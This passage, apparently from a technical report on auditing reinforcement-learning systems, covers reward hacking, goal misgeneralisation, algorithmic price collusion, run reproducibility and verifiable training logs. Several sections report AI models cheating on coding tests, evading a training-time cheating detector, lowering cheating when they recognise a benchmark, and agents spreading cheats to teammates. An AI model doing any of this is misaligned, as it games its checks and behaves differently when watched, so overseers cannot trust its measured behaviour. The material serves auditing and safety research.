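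Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If it earns reward for both the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, because cleaning the kitchen adds only 1 to the owner's value and so can at most cancel out a one-room difference in the rewarded rooms.

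The second result assumes that the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. If the robot can instead clean a room with some probability, the safe proxy becomes hackable. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, for a proxy return of 0.5 and a true return of 1.5. Another cleans only the attic, 60 per cent of the time, for 0.6 on both. This policy has a higher proxy return than the first but a lower true return.

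Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Over all policies that choose actions by probability, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same value. The proof relies on expected return being a sum of rewards, each weighted by how often the policy collects it. Each reward function therefore has one direction in the space of visit frequencies along which its return rises fastest. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward differ, and the policy can shift its frequencies slightly in any direction, some shift raises one return and lowers the other. Restricting the set to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not remove the problem. If the set of policies is finite, however, there is always some unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and still distinguishes between policies.

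PPO and GRPO train policies that choose actions by probability, so an auditor should not expect any simplified reward for them to be safe by construction. But the theorem assumes finite environments and shows only that hacking could happen. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because it treats a policy that scores badly but behaves very well as just as much of a problem as one that scores well but behaves very badly. They also stress that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking in practice. In earlier experiments they cite, Pan and colleagues built proxies for nine settings, and optimising them led to hacking in five.

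*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition that is easier to test: hacking occurs if the trained policy has a lower true return than a base policy. In one of its cases, a few automated cars regulate traffic among human drivers, and optimising the proxy produced a policy with a lower true return than typical human driving. For the warehouse, the base policy could be the old controller, and near misses counted by ceiling cameras that played no part in training could measure the true return. This test needs only a trustworthy second measurement, but it would miss a policy that exploits its reward and still beats a poor base policy.

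### Language models that cheat on tests

Language models trained to write code receive reward when their programs pass automatic tests. The tests are a proxy for working software, and a model can pass them by hard-coding the expected answers or tampering with the code that runs them. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), by the independent AI evaluator METR, documented such behaviour in OpenAI's o3. METR had also seen similar behaviour in other companies' models and considered it a general phenomenon.

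*Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models on tasks with built-in shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Exploit rates ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for a DeepSeek-R1 model. Of two related DeepSeek models given the same tasks, the one trained with more reinforcement learning exploited the shortcuts substantially more often.

Experiments in which researchers train the model themselves give more direct evidence. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model under reinforcement learning learned to submit wrong solutions along with its own test function, which always reported success. By the end of training, it did this in 49.8 per cent of responses when the evaluation prompt matched the training prompt. A regulariser, an extra term in the training objective, suppressed the behaviour without anyone having to identify the exploit first.

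*HACKTRACE* (2026) tested whether a penalty for cheating works. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on 200 programming problems in a set-up where it learns to cheat. The reward was 1 for passing the visible tests, minus a penalty weight times a detector's suspicion score between 0 and 1. With the paper's own detector and a weight of 1, longer training ended with no cheating and honest solutions to 21.3 per cent of the held-out problems. A penalty based on the model's self-reports ended with 50.9 per cent cheating and 12.5 per cent honest solutions. The cheating models would still have had better visible test results, because shortcuts count as passes. At half the weight, the paper's detector did worse than self-reports.

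A third detector used only the words in the code. Its AUC was 0.96 at first. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen cheat looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest solution, so 0.5 is no better than chance. When the detector was used in training with a penalty weight of 10, its AUC fell to 0.14 by step 240. By then the model had largely stopped writing comments in its shortcuts, the detector scored 339 of 344 shortcuts below 0.5, and cheating was back to 46 per cent of passing attempts. The paper's own detector, which was not used in that training run, flagged 96 per cent of those shortcuts. A detector used in training becomes part of the proxy, and its score is then poor evidence that cheating has stopped, so an auditor needs a detector that training has not used.

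Rewards based on human preferences have the same weakness. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing. The reward model's score kept rising, but results on outside benchmarks eventually declined. To counter this, they had a second language model periodically read training rollouts and write new penalties for habits that the reward model seemed to reward. With these penalties, the models could be trained for longer and did better on the outside benchmarks.

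An auditor who checks only general benchmarks can miss reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately biased the judge that assigns the reward, for example towards answers that praise themselves, and tracked a second reward without that bias. The biased reward rose while the unbiased one fell or levelled off, and the point at which they diverged varied greatly between runs. The affected models did worse on tests in their own domain, but some lost almost nothing on general benchmarks.

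The newest models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, an independent set of safety tests, measures how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a file that another team was still using. In November 2026 the tracker recorded cheating rates of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The rate for the slightly older Gemini 3.8 Flash was 62.8 per cent, as Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. These are tests of finished models, so they do not show how much of the difference comes from training rewards.

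Models cheat more often on harder tests. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated in 37.5 per cent of attempts at programming problems with no honest solution, and in 20.0 per cent when instructed not to. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated in 45.0 per cent of attempts without the instruction and 37.5 per cent with it. The instruction does not reliably reduce cheating. On impossible tasks that involved operating a graphical interface, it cut Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3 to 3.8 per cent, but Opus 4.6 cheated more often with the instruction (31.6 per cent) than without it (24.0 per cent).

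A model may also have a low cheating rate because it recognises the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 often cheats and added one line to the prompt, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Its cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while its predecessor's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a few days' work on a single environment, and its author calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, a published rate would be closer to a lower bound on cheating in ordinary use.

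Cheating can spread between agents whose parameters never change. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work, 94 per cent of those who saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. Agents were also given a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. An agent's policy responds partly to its recent history, so a cheating rate measured on agents working alone may not apply to the same agents in a team.

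### The right reward and the wrong goal

A policy can also break the rule when the reward is correct. The vehicle that learned to slow down at a certain distance, whatever the scanner reported, was one example. Another would be a vehicle that learned to slow down at yellow floor markings because every busy crossing in its training warehouse had them. In a warehouse without markings, it would still drive competently but would not slow down at occupied crossings.

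Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where a policy keeps its skills in a new environment but earns little reward there because it appears to pursue a different goal. An auditor cannot find the problem by reading the reward function, which is correct, or by looking at the training curve, which would be the same for a policy with the intended goal.

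Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin that gives a reward of 10. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the trained agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end, consistently across random seeds. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level generalised to coins anywhere in the level.

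In a second experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Training had given it no reason to favour either colour or shape, so the reward function does not settle which choice is correct, and the designers could have intended either.

Training data may contain too few exceptions to correct the policy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains that when the two goals rarely call for different behaviour, a policy with the wrong goal is still almost optimal on average. Suppose one crossing in 10,000 is occupied but unmarked, and the policy that follows the markings has a near miss there, receiving a reward of −10 instead of 0.2. This lowers its average return per crossing by only about 0.001, and about 90%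 of batches of 1,000 crossings contain no such case.

The paper's remedy is to change which situations training emphasises. Regret is the gap between a policy's return in an environment and the best return possible there. Training to minimise the largest regret gives weight to the unmarked crossing, however rarely it occurs, because the regret there is 10.2. This approach showed promise in the paper's experiments, but training can only emphasise situations that the simulator can generate. An auditor faces the same difficulty when choosing tests. The auditor can either vary the cues that appeared together in training or search inside the network for the objective it has learned.

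### Pricing agents that learn to keep prices high

A policy may also break the spirit of a rule that its reward leaves out. A firm that trains a pricing agent normally rewards it for profit, which is what the firm wants. Under competition law, however, firms must not agree with rivals to keep prices high. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes algorithmic collusion as independent pricing algorithms learning to keep prices above the competitive level, and credits the standard demonstration to Calvano and colleagues.

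In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated a market in which two firms sold similar products and each used its own Q-learning program to set its price. In every round, each program simultaneously chose one of 15 prices, customers bought one of the products or neither, and each program received its firm's profit as its reward. The programs could observe both prices from the previous round but had no other way to communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate.

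In the baseline market, each unit costs 1 to make. If each firm sets the best price for itself given the other's price, both charge about 1.47 and earn 0.22 per round. If they acted as a single monopolist, both would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.34. The programs' profits were typically 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, or between 0.30 and 0.33. With four firms, profits were still more than halfway to the monopoly level.

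To find out how the programs sustained the high prices, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price too, and over the next several rounds both prices rose back to their old level. Such a response can make undercutting unprofitable. A firm that undercuts a rival charging the monopoly price can earn at most about 0.41 in that round, a gain of 0.07. If one round at competitive prices follows, the firm loses 0.11 after discounting at the 0.95 used in the experiment. Q-learning includes that loss in its estimate of the price cut's value, so keeping the price up becomes the greedy action.

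Economists have objected that the programs learn far too slowly for a real market. They needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, and 500,000 rounds with hourly price changes would take 57 years. One reply is that firms can train the programs in a simulator before release, but this only partly answers the objection, because the programs in the experiment learned against each other, whereas a real firm would have to guess its rival's algorithm. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer gave a stronger reply in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). Their pricing agents, built on language models, reached high prices quickly, without long training in the market.

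Another objection is that the programs have simply failed to learn how to compete. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes showed in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing* (2024) that programs with no memory of past prices can also charge high prices. Such programs cannot punish a price cut because they have no record of it. In their simulations, prices stayed high when a program updated only its estimate for the price it had charged, but came close to the competitive level when it also calculated what the other prices would have earned. In a simulated financial market, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that trading agents earned excess profits in both ways, some through learned threats and others through biases that their learning methods shared.

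The forced price cut in the Calvano experiment answers this objection, because a mere failure to explore would not explain why the other program cut its price in response and later restored it. Profits also fell when the researchers gave future profits less weight in the programs' learning, as expected if the threat of later losses keeps prices high. These results do not show that punishment sustains every high price among learning agents. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because better exploration might correct a failure to learn but could also help programs discover punishments that work.

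In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues found that margins rose at German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software, but only where those stations had local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted it. One would expect this pattern if the software weakens competition. But the researchers had to infer adoption from abrupt changes in how stations set prices, and they could not observe whether the software used reinforcement learning.

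Buyers pay the higher price even if this is not legally collusion. American and European law generally requires an agreement or some form of coordination between firms, and these programs made no agreement. Harrington's *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018) proposes prohibiting the pricing algorithms themselves if they support high prices by rewarding and punishing rivals. Investigators would then examine how an algorithm responds to prices instead of looking for messages between managers. They could place a frozen pricing policy in a simulated market, cut a rival's price for one round and record what the policy does next.

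## What can be repeated and recorded

An auditor who wants to know how a policy came to behave as it does could ask the developer to train it again from the same code, settings and seed. Unlike most software, deep reinforcement learning may give different results when it runs twice on the same input, so the repeat can produce a policy that acts differently from the one under audit. In that case, only a record of the original run can show where the released policy came from.

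### How a rounding difference becomes a different policy

Computers store a network's numbers with limited precision and round the result of almost every operation. The order in which numbers are added can therefore change their total. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 leaves it at 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, which brings the total to 1.01.

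A graphics processor (GPU) adds long lists of numbers in parallel. It may split a sum across thousands of lanes and combine the partial results in a pattern specific to the hardware, as Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B*. The order of the additions can also vary between runs on the same device. *Mojo* (2026) lists several causes, including lanes that add to a shared total in whatever order they finish and libraries that choose between versions of an operation while the program runs. The seed fixes the random numbers, such as the initial parameters, but not the order of the arithmetic.

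Small differences can grow during any neural network's training. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing one bit of the initial parameters led to a vastly different final model. Reinforcement learning adds another way for small differences to grow, because the policy collects its own data.

The warehouse vehicle's program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and drives on if the number is below the policy's probability of driving on. In the common 32-bit format, a last-digit difference in a probability between 0.5 and 1 is about 0.00000006, which changes the action about once in 17 million decisions, and more often as the difference grows from update to update. In the earlier REINFORCE example, a vehicle that drives on at the third crossing and has a near miss lowers its probability of driving on from 0.71 to 0.11. If the vehicle slows down there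 instead in a repeat of the run and earns 0.2, the probability falls only to 0.68. The first vehicle then mostly slows down and the second mostly drives on, so they collect different data.

*On the Design Space of Discrete Diffusion Online Adaptation for Molecular Optimization* (2026) describes the same cascade in a system that proposes molecules and learns from their scores. Tiny differences in the network's output can lead to different molecules in later rounds. A repeated run can also differ in its rewards, because the program that computes a molecule's shape sometimes restarts at random. When molecules were scored again, typically fewer than 1 per cent received a slightly different score.

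### Five runs from one seed

Repeated runs of the same seed can give very different results. In *Beyond Model Capacity*, Lin, Yeh and Kao (2026) used PPO to train 100 models that each picked 15 of 103 Taiwanese shares every day. They also ran one seed five times on the same device. In a test period from January 2025 to July 2026, the five runs' excess returns over a passive portfolio ranged from −83.1 to +306.7 per cent, so a single run could have suggested either a clear failure or a large success.

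The researchers confirmed that two processes with the same seed start from bit-identical networks, and they attribute the spread to the order in which the GPU does arithmetic. They suggest that a last-digit difference in a share's score can change which shares make the top 15, which then changes the next batch of training data, but they did not measure this mechanism.

The five policies may have been more alike than their returns suggest. In a related experiment, Lin and colleagues trained networks to imitate a simple trading rule. Pairs of networks that started from the same parameters had an average of 13.67 of their 15 shares in common each day, yet their returns differed by up to 311 percentage points. An auditor comparing two runs should compare their actions as well as their returns.

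Variation between runs can also look like an improvement. When Lin and colleagues tuned their training settings, five runs with the best new setting beat the original runs by 13.4 points in validation. Five more runs with the original settings also beat the original runs, by 8.2 points.

### Making runs repeat, and what it costs

Training runs can also be repeated exactly. *GzDRL* (Haridevan, Kang and Shan, 2026) presents a training system built around Gazebo, a widely used robot simulator. Most set-ups pass observations and actions between the policy and Gazebo as messages whose timing varies, so an action may arrive several simulation steps late. GzDRL runs both in one process and advances the simulation only after the action has arrived. The researchers trained a simulated drone five times to hover, using PPO and the same seed. At every stage of training, the saved checkpoints had identical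 hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file) across the five runs, so the parameters matched exactly.

Across five seeds, the final returns had a standard deviation of 7.05 per cent of their mean. The test covered one simple task on fixed hardware, and the policy received the simulator's state readings instead of camera images. The result shows that reinforcement learning can be repeatable, but doesn't establish that larger systems are. Removing the messages also made the simulation faster. On a workstation, GzDRL ran about 30 times as many steps per second as the message-based set-up.

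Fixing the order of arithmetic on a GPU, by contrast, usually slows the computation, because the hardware can no longer use the fastest order. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) gives figures for language models. Their arithmetic depends on how many requests the machine processes together, so the same prompt can produce a different answer when other users' traffic changes. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, removed this dependence, but doing so slowed processing by about 61.5 per cent. The SGLang team, which develops a program for running language models, later reduced the slowdown to about 34 per cent.

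SGLang's developers also worked with a project called slime to make reinforcement learning on language models fully repeatable. Usually one program generates the answers and another trains on them. The two can compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, so the model in effect trains on answers from a slightly different policy. The work with slime solved this problem too.

A run that repeats on one machine may still differ on another. Donaghy and colleagues use "determinism" for getting the same result on the same machine and "reproducibility" for getting it, bit for bit, on different hardware. To make runs reproducible, they fixed the order of every sum and the rounding of combined operations. They also replaced the random-number generators, because different makes of processor produce different sequences from the same seed. Ordinary deterministic settings guarantee less,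 and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that PyTorch's setting can slow training and may not cover every operation.

None of these measures reduces the differences between seeds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs of one algorithm on a simulated running robot, with only the seed changed. When the researchers split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed significantly.

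An auditor needs both exact repeats of the original training run and runs with other seeds. If the warehouse developer can rebuild the vehicle's policy bit for bit, the auditor can confirm which code and settings produced it. But if nine other seeds all produce policies that don't stop at occupied crossings, the training method is unreliable, and the developer may not get a safe policy the next time it retrains the vehicle.

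### What a record has to hold

Developers need to record everything that goes into a run if they can repeat it, and what happens during the run if they can't. For the warehouse vehicle, the record would include the following.

| Record | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Training code, settings and library versions | Programs that implement the same algorithm can compute different updates |
| Every version of the reward code, with dates of use | The reward may have changed during training |
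| Environment version and reset seeds | The same actions can lead to different states in another version |
| Rollouts, with action probabilities and the rewards the learner received | Advantages depend on all of these |
| Full checkpoints, including the critic, optimiser and random-number state | The policy's parameters alone do not determine the next update |
| Decision log after release | Training records do not show what the vehicle did in use |

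The code matters because small implementation choices can determine whether a reinforcement learning algorithm converges, as Rawat notes. *FSPO* (2026), a study of GRPO, links its reported results to the exact version of the source code, a flag for uncommitted changes, a fingerprint of the settings, and a log of actions and outcomes.

Checkpoints often leave out information needed to resume training exactly. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) stores the parameters together with the optimiser's internal averages, the random-number state, the learning-rate schedule, the step counters and the position in the training data. The averages matter because many optimisers update parameters using a running average of recent gradients instead of the latest gradient alone. Suppose the average for one parameter is −1 and the next gradient is +0.5. With weights of 0.9 on the old average and 0.1 on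 the new gradient, the average becomes −0.85. A program that restarts from the parameters alone begins with an average of 0 and gets +0.05, so it moves the parameter in the opposite direction.

Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two averages for every parameter, so a full checkpoint stores three numbers per parameter. In 32-bit format, a checkpoint of the vehicle's 4,546-parameter network takes 55 kilobytes, and saving one after each of a million updates would take 55 gigabytes. For a network with 7 billion trainable parameters, a single checkpoint takes 84 gigabytes. Developers of large models therefore save checkpoints at intervals, and an auditor has to recompute the updates in between.

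The reward record should include the reward the learner actually received. If the training code clips rewards, as in the earlier example, anyone relying on a log of the original reward will explain the policy's behaviour wrongly. The reward function can also change during a run. Baldo and colleagues had a language model write new penalties as training went on, so the final version of their reward would not explain the early updates.

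After release, the decision log should record the checkpoint in use, each observation, the policy's internal state, the random number drawn, the chosen action and any intervention by a shield. A vehicle that makes one decision a second for ten hours a day produces 36,000 entries daily, which take little space unless they include camera images. For a language model, the log should also contain the answer, because the prompt and checkpoint may not be enough to reproduce it. Certification schemes may require such logs, and investigators need them to trace a behaviour back to its training.

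### Hash chains and exact replay

A log is weak evidence if its owner could have edited it without leaving a trace. Developers can make edits detectable with a cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, which turns any file into a number of fixed length. Changing one character produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash. Liu uses the function to link the entries of a training log:

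$$h_0=H(\text{init}),\qquad h_t=H(h_{t-1}\,\|\,\text{payload}_t)$$

H is the hash function, the payload is the record of step t, and the double bar means that the program joins the two items before hashing them. For the vehicle, the program first hashes an initial record. After each step, it joins the previous hash to that step's observation, action and reward, and hashes the result.

If somebody changes the reward at step 500 from −10 to 0, an auditor who recomputes the chain gets a different hash at step 500 and at every later step, because each hash depends on the one before. Liu tested such a change on the first record in a copy of a log, and the checking program rejected the copy at that record.

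However, Liu deliberately left the other hashes in that copy unchanged. A forger with the whole log could recompute them all and produce a consistent chain. To detect this, someone else must already hold the original final hash. For AI systems that modify themselves, Hatta proposes signed logs that allow additions but no changes, modelled on the public logs of website security certificates.

Exact replay checks the log against the environment. The program resets the simulator with the recorded seed and applies the recorded actions one at a time. After each action, it compares the resulting state, reward and end-of-episode signals with the log, and every number has to match exactly. Liu ran about 2.9 million of these checks on two small tasks, and all passed.

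Replay takes the actions from the log, so it doesn't test whether a particular policy chose them. An auditor can test that by running the checkpoint on the logged observations and selecting actions with the logged random numbers. Liu's log also contains a hash of the checkpoint before and after each update. These hashes establish the sequence of checkpoints, but the auditor would have to recompute an update to confirm that the recorded data produced it.

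An early version of Liu's log hashed an annotation that had no effect on training, so two identical runs could have different hashes. Liu fixed this by hashing only the step number and the fingerprints of the gradient and the two checkpoints.

An auditor cannot reset a physical warehouse to the moment before somebody stepped into the aisle. The auditor can rerun the vehicle's policy on the logged readings, but cannot confirm that the readings were right or find out what would have happened if the vehicle had acted differently.

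Even in a simulator, a valid log is evidence of what ran but not of why, and the developer who kept it may still have been dishonest. A developer could train 20 policies and submit only the best one's log, or leave out embarrassing episodes before computing any hashes, and the hash chain would still be valid.

### Verifying a training run from outside

Proof-of-learning checks whether a training run took place as its developer describes. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) credits Jia and colleagues with the first formal version, in 2021. The developer saves checkpoints and the batches of data used between them. A verifier loads a checkpoint, trains on the recorded batches and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Even an honestly reported run gives slightly different results when repeated, so the verifier accepts any result within a set distance of the saved checkpoint,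 as *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains.

Later researchers found ways to construct false proofs with little computation. If a forger can produce a second set of records that passes the check for the same model, the verifier cannot tell which data the developer used. Small deliberate changes can also pass because the check tolerates rounding differences. *OVIG* (2026) sets a limit on the differences between honest runs on different hardware, but it does not cover attacks on the optimiser's state.

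Xia and colleagues remove the tolerance by making the computation deterministic. Their system checks a company that fine-tunes a language model for a client. After the company seals its records with hashes, the auditor chooses training steps at random, so the company can't prepare just those steps. For each step, the auditor loads the nearest earlier checkpoint, repeats the training up to that step and compares the results. In separate tests, the researchers reproduced 2,100 training steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

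The auditor's chance of finding a problem depends on the number of steps checked. If k of N steps are false and the auditor picks s different steps at random, the probability of picking at least one false step is:

$$P=1-\binom{N-k}{s}\Big/\binom{N}{s}$$

If an auditor checks ten of 200 steps at random, the chance of picking a false one is 5 per cent when one step is false and 23 per cent when five are. To have a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of five false steps, the auditor would need to check 74. Replaying the steps that lead up to each chosen step can raise the chance of detection, but it takes longer.

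Xia and colleagues also tried checking suspicious steps more often. They identified these steps by the size of each update and by changes in the loss, which measures the model's error. The suspicious group contained 9 of the 15 steps with an altered learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 skipped updates. With sample sizes chosen to give a 90 per cent chance of picking a false step, this approach cut audit time by 49 and 67 per cent in two tests with altered learning rates. When the skipped updates fell outside the suspicious group, it took 38 per cent longer than uniform sampling. The researchers chose the sample sizes knowing where the false steps were, which a real auditor would not know.

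Donaghy and colleagues released Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, along with its training data, code and a checkpoint from every 100 steps, so that the public could check the entire training run. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and check that the result matches exactly. Each volunteer can check only a small part of the run, but many together could cover all of it. The run was pretraining on a fixed collection of text, so the auditors did not have to check how a policy gathered its data.

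Developers who can't disclose their data could use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces an auditor that a calculation followed a public procedure without revealing its private inputs. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) cites a method that takes just under a second per update for a network with 10 million parameters. At one second each, a million updates would take almost 12 days. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves only the score that a hidden set of parameters achieves on a stated objective, which doesn't show how the developer trained the model.

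In reinforcement learning, an auditor also has to verify the rollouts. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a language model trained with rollouts from computers that its organisers did not control. Each computer had to submit a compact record of its calculations with its answers. According to the paper, the organisers could check this record up to 100 times faster than the computer had generated the answers. They could also check a random sample, since the computers did not know which answers would be sampled. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) uses short fingerprints of the network's internal activity to confirm that rollouts came from the right checkpoint, with some tolerance for hardware differences.

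Both systems protect the organiser of a run from dishonest helpers. An auditor who distrusts the organiser also has to confirm that the environment responded as logged, that the stated reward code scored the rollouts, and that the update turned one checkpoint into the next. Bit-exact reinforcement learning would let the auditor recompute a whole round of training in a simulator. If people supplied the rewards, the auditor could check only that the training program used the recorded ratings.

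Sampling can also miss a single false step. Xia and colleagues point out that such a step does not invalidate the steps after it, because each may follow correctly from the altered parameters. In reinforcement learning, the altered policy would also collect its own genuine rollouts. If a developer secretly made one update that taught the vehicle to ignore the scanner, thousands of later updates could pass every check while the behaviour remained.

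### Six properties that can disagree

A policy can be hard to describe even when its log is perfect. Liu therefore divides auditability into six properties and tests each separately. The tests cover the networks described earlier, eight for each of two toy tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and swinging up a jointed arm (Acrobot). On CartPole, the results differed considerably between properties.

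| Property | Test | CartPole result |
|---|---|---|
| Trace integrity | Hash chain and exact replay | All checks passed |
| Lossless coding | Recovery of the exact log from a compressed version | Passed, though ordinary compression gave a smaller file |
| Rule coverage | Share of decisions for which the extracted rules had a match | 98.3 per cent with all eight rule sets combined |
| Behavioural agreement | Share of fresh states where two networks chose the same action | 51.4 per cent |
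| Composition quality | Return of a policy built from all eight rule sets | 206, against an average of 331 for the networks themselves |
| Value-model reliability | Usefulness of separately learned estimates of action values | Failed, with a return of 9 out of a possible 500 |

The 51.4 per cent comes from one pair of networks, which Liu compared on 10,000 fresh states. Their rule sets overlapped by 0.58, close to the average of 0.56 for all 28 pairs, and gave the same action for all 77 conditions they shared.

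But the two networks behaved very differently in states that the other had reached. In 5,000 states that the second network had reached, the first chose the same action 4,994 times, while the second divided its choices almost evenly between the two actions. In the states that the first network had reached, the second chose a single action every time. One possible explanation for the gap between rules and behaviour, which Liu did not test, is that the rules divided each measurement into only four bins, so two networks could share a rule for a bin and still act differently in most of the states inside it.

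This is a small study by a single author, and Liu did not test replay on different hardware. Liu recommends reporting the six results separately. An average would hide the difference between a log that passed every check and networks that agreed no more often than chance.

### Recording why the reward changed

In the earlier warehouse example, a new delivery contract raised the reward for an uneventful drive from +1 to +2. An auditor could use a hash chain to check when the number changed, but would want to know who approved the change and whether anybody noticed that the vehicle would now drive on at a risk of up to 2.2 per cent instead of 1 per cent. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) proposes a document for recording such decisions.

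A Reward Report has six sections. The first gives basic details of the system and the dates when the reward function is in use. The section on optimisation intent explains the goal, the measures included in the reward, those the designers watch but leave out, and known cases of reward hacking. Three more sections describe who is affected and how they can contest a decision, how the system is implemented, and how it is tested. The last section sets out when the developers will review the report and which events should trigger an earlier review. It also contains a changelog with the reasons for each update.

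In the warehouse, one of the measures left out of the reward could be near misses counted by ceiling cameras. The changelog would record the new contract, the change from +1 to +2 and the expected effect on the vehicle's risk threshold. If the cameras later recorded more near misses, the developers could compare that result with what they had expected.

Model cards, the more familiar format, describe a trained model and its performance. Gilbert and colleagues argue that a series of model cards would not be enough for a system that keeps changing. Model cards do not record why the designers chose a learning algorithm, what they expected from it or what evidence would prove them wrong. They also include little about how the system changes its surroundings, and those changes may affect the data it learns from.

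Gilbert and colleagues' main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022. Users could flag inappropriate replies, and Meta planned to use this feedback in later versions. The researchers worked with the chatbot's designers and drew on its published model cards. They ask how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would lead it to take the chatbot offline, and who could veto its public operation. An auditor would need these answers before relying on tests of any one version.

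Gilbert and colleagues also wrote reports for a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic-control project, and they set up a public repository for contributions from others. These examples show that the format can describe very different systems, but they aren't evidence that companies have adopted it for their own products, where somebody would have to keep the changelog up to date for years.

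## Tracing a behaviour to the experience that taught it

Suppose the warehouse vehicle drives through an occupied crossing and hits somebody. The developer has kept complete records, and the investigator wants to know which training experience taught the vehicle to drive on there. This is a causal question about whether the vehicle would have slowed down if that experience had been left out of its training. The direct test is to retrain the vehicle without the experience. But a log may hold millions of experiences, each test takes a training run, and two runs can differ even on the same data. Researchers have therefore developed attribution methods, which use calculations on the original run to estimate the effect of removing an experience.

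### Scoring examples by their gradients

Most attribution methods come from supervised learning, where the training data are fixed. Influence functions, for example, estimate how a model's performance would change if training left out one example, as *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues published in 2020, is simpler and works in four steps:

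1. Choose a number f that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of driving on at the crossing.
2. At a given update, calculate the gradient of f, the direction that raises f fastest.
3. Calculate the direction g in which the training example pushed the parameters at that update.
4. Multiply the two directions entry by entry, add up the products and multiply the sum by the learning rate. Then add up the results for every update that used the example.

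As a formula, with B for the batch of examples in update j and η for the learning rate, the score of example z is:

$$\text{score}(z)=\sum_{j:\,z\in B_j}\eta_j\,\nabla f(\theta_j)\cdot g(\theta_j,z)$$

Suppose a network has only two parameters, the gradient of f is (2, −1), and the example pushed the parameters in the direction (0.5, 0.3). Their dot product is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3, or 0.7. With a learning rate of 0.1, the example raised the log-probability of driving on by about 0.07. The formula for policy churn contains the same kind of product, but here the investigator starts from one state and looks for the updates that affected it.

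These methods assume that removing one example leaves the others unchanged. This assumption fails in reinforcement learning, because a vehicle that had not learned from an early near miss would later have recorded different trips. An investigator can still calculate the scores, but Hu, Wu and colleagues warn in *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) that the scores would deviate from the true effect of removing an example, with errors that may grow exponentially from one round of training to the next.

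### Replay and recollection

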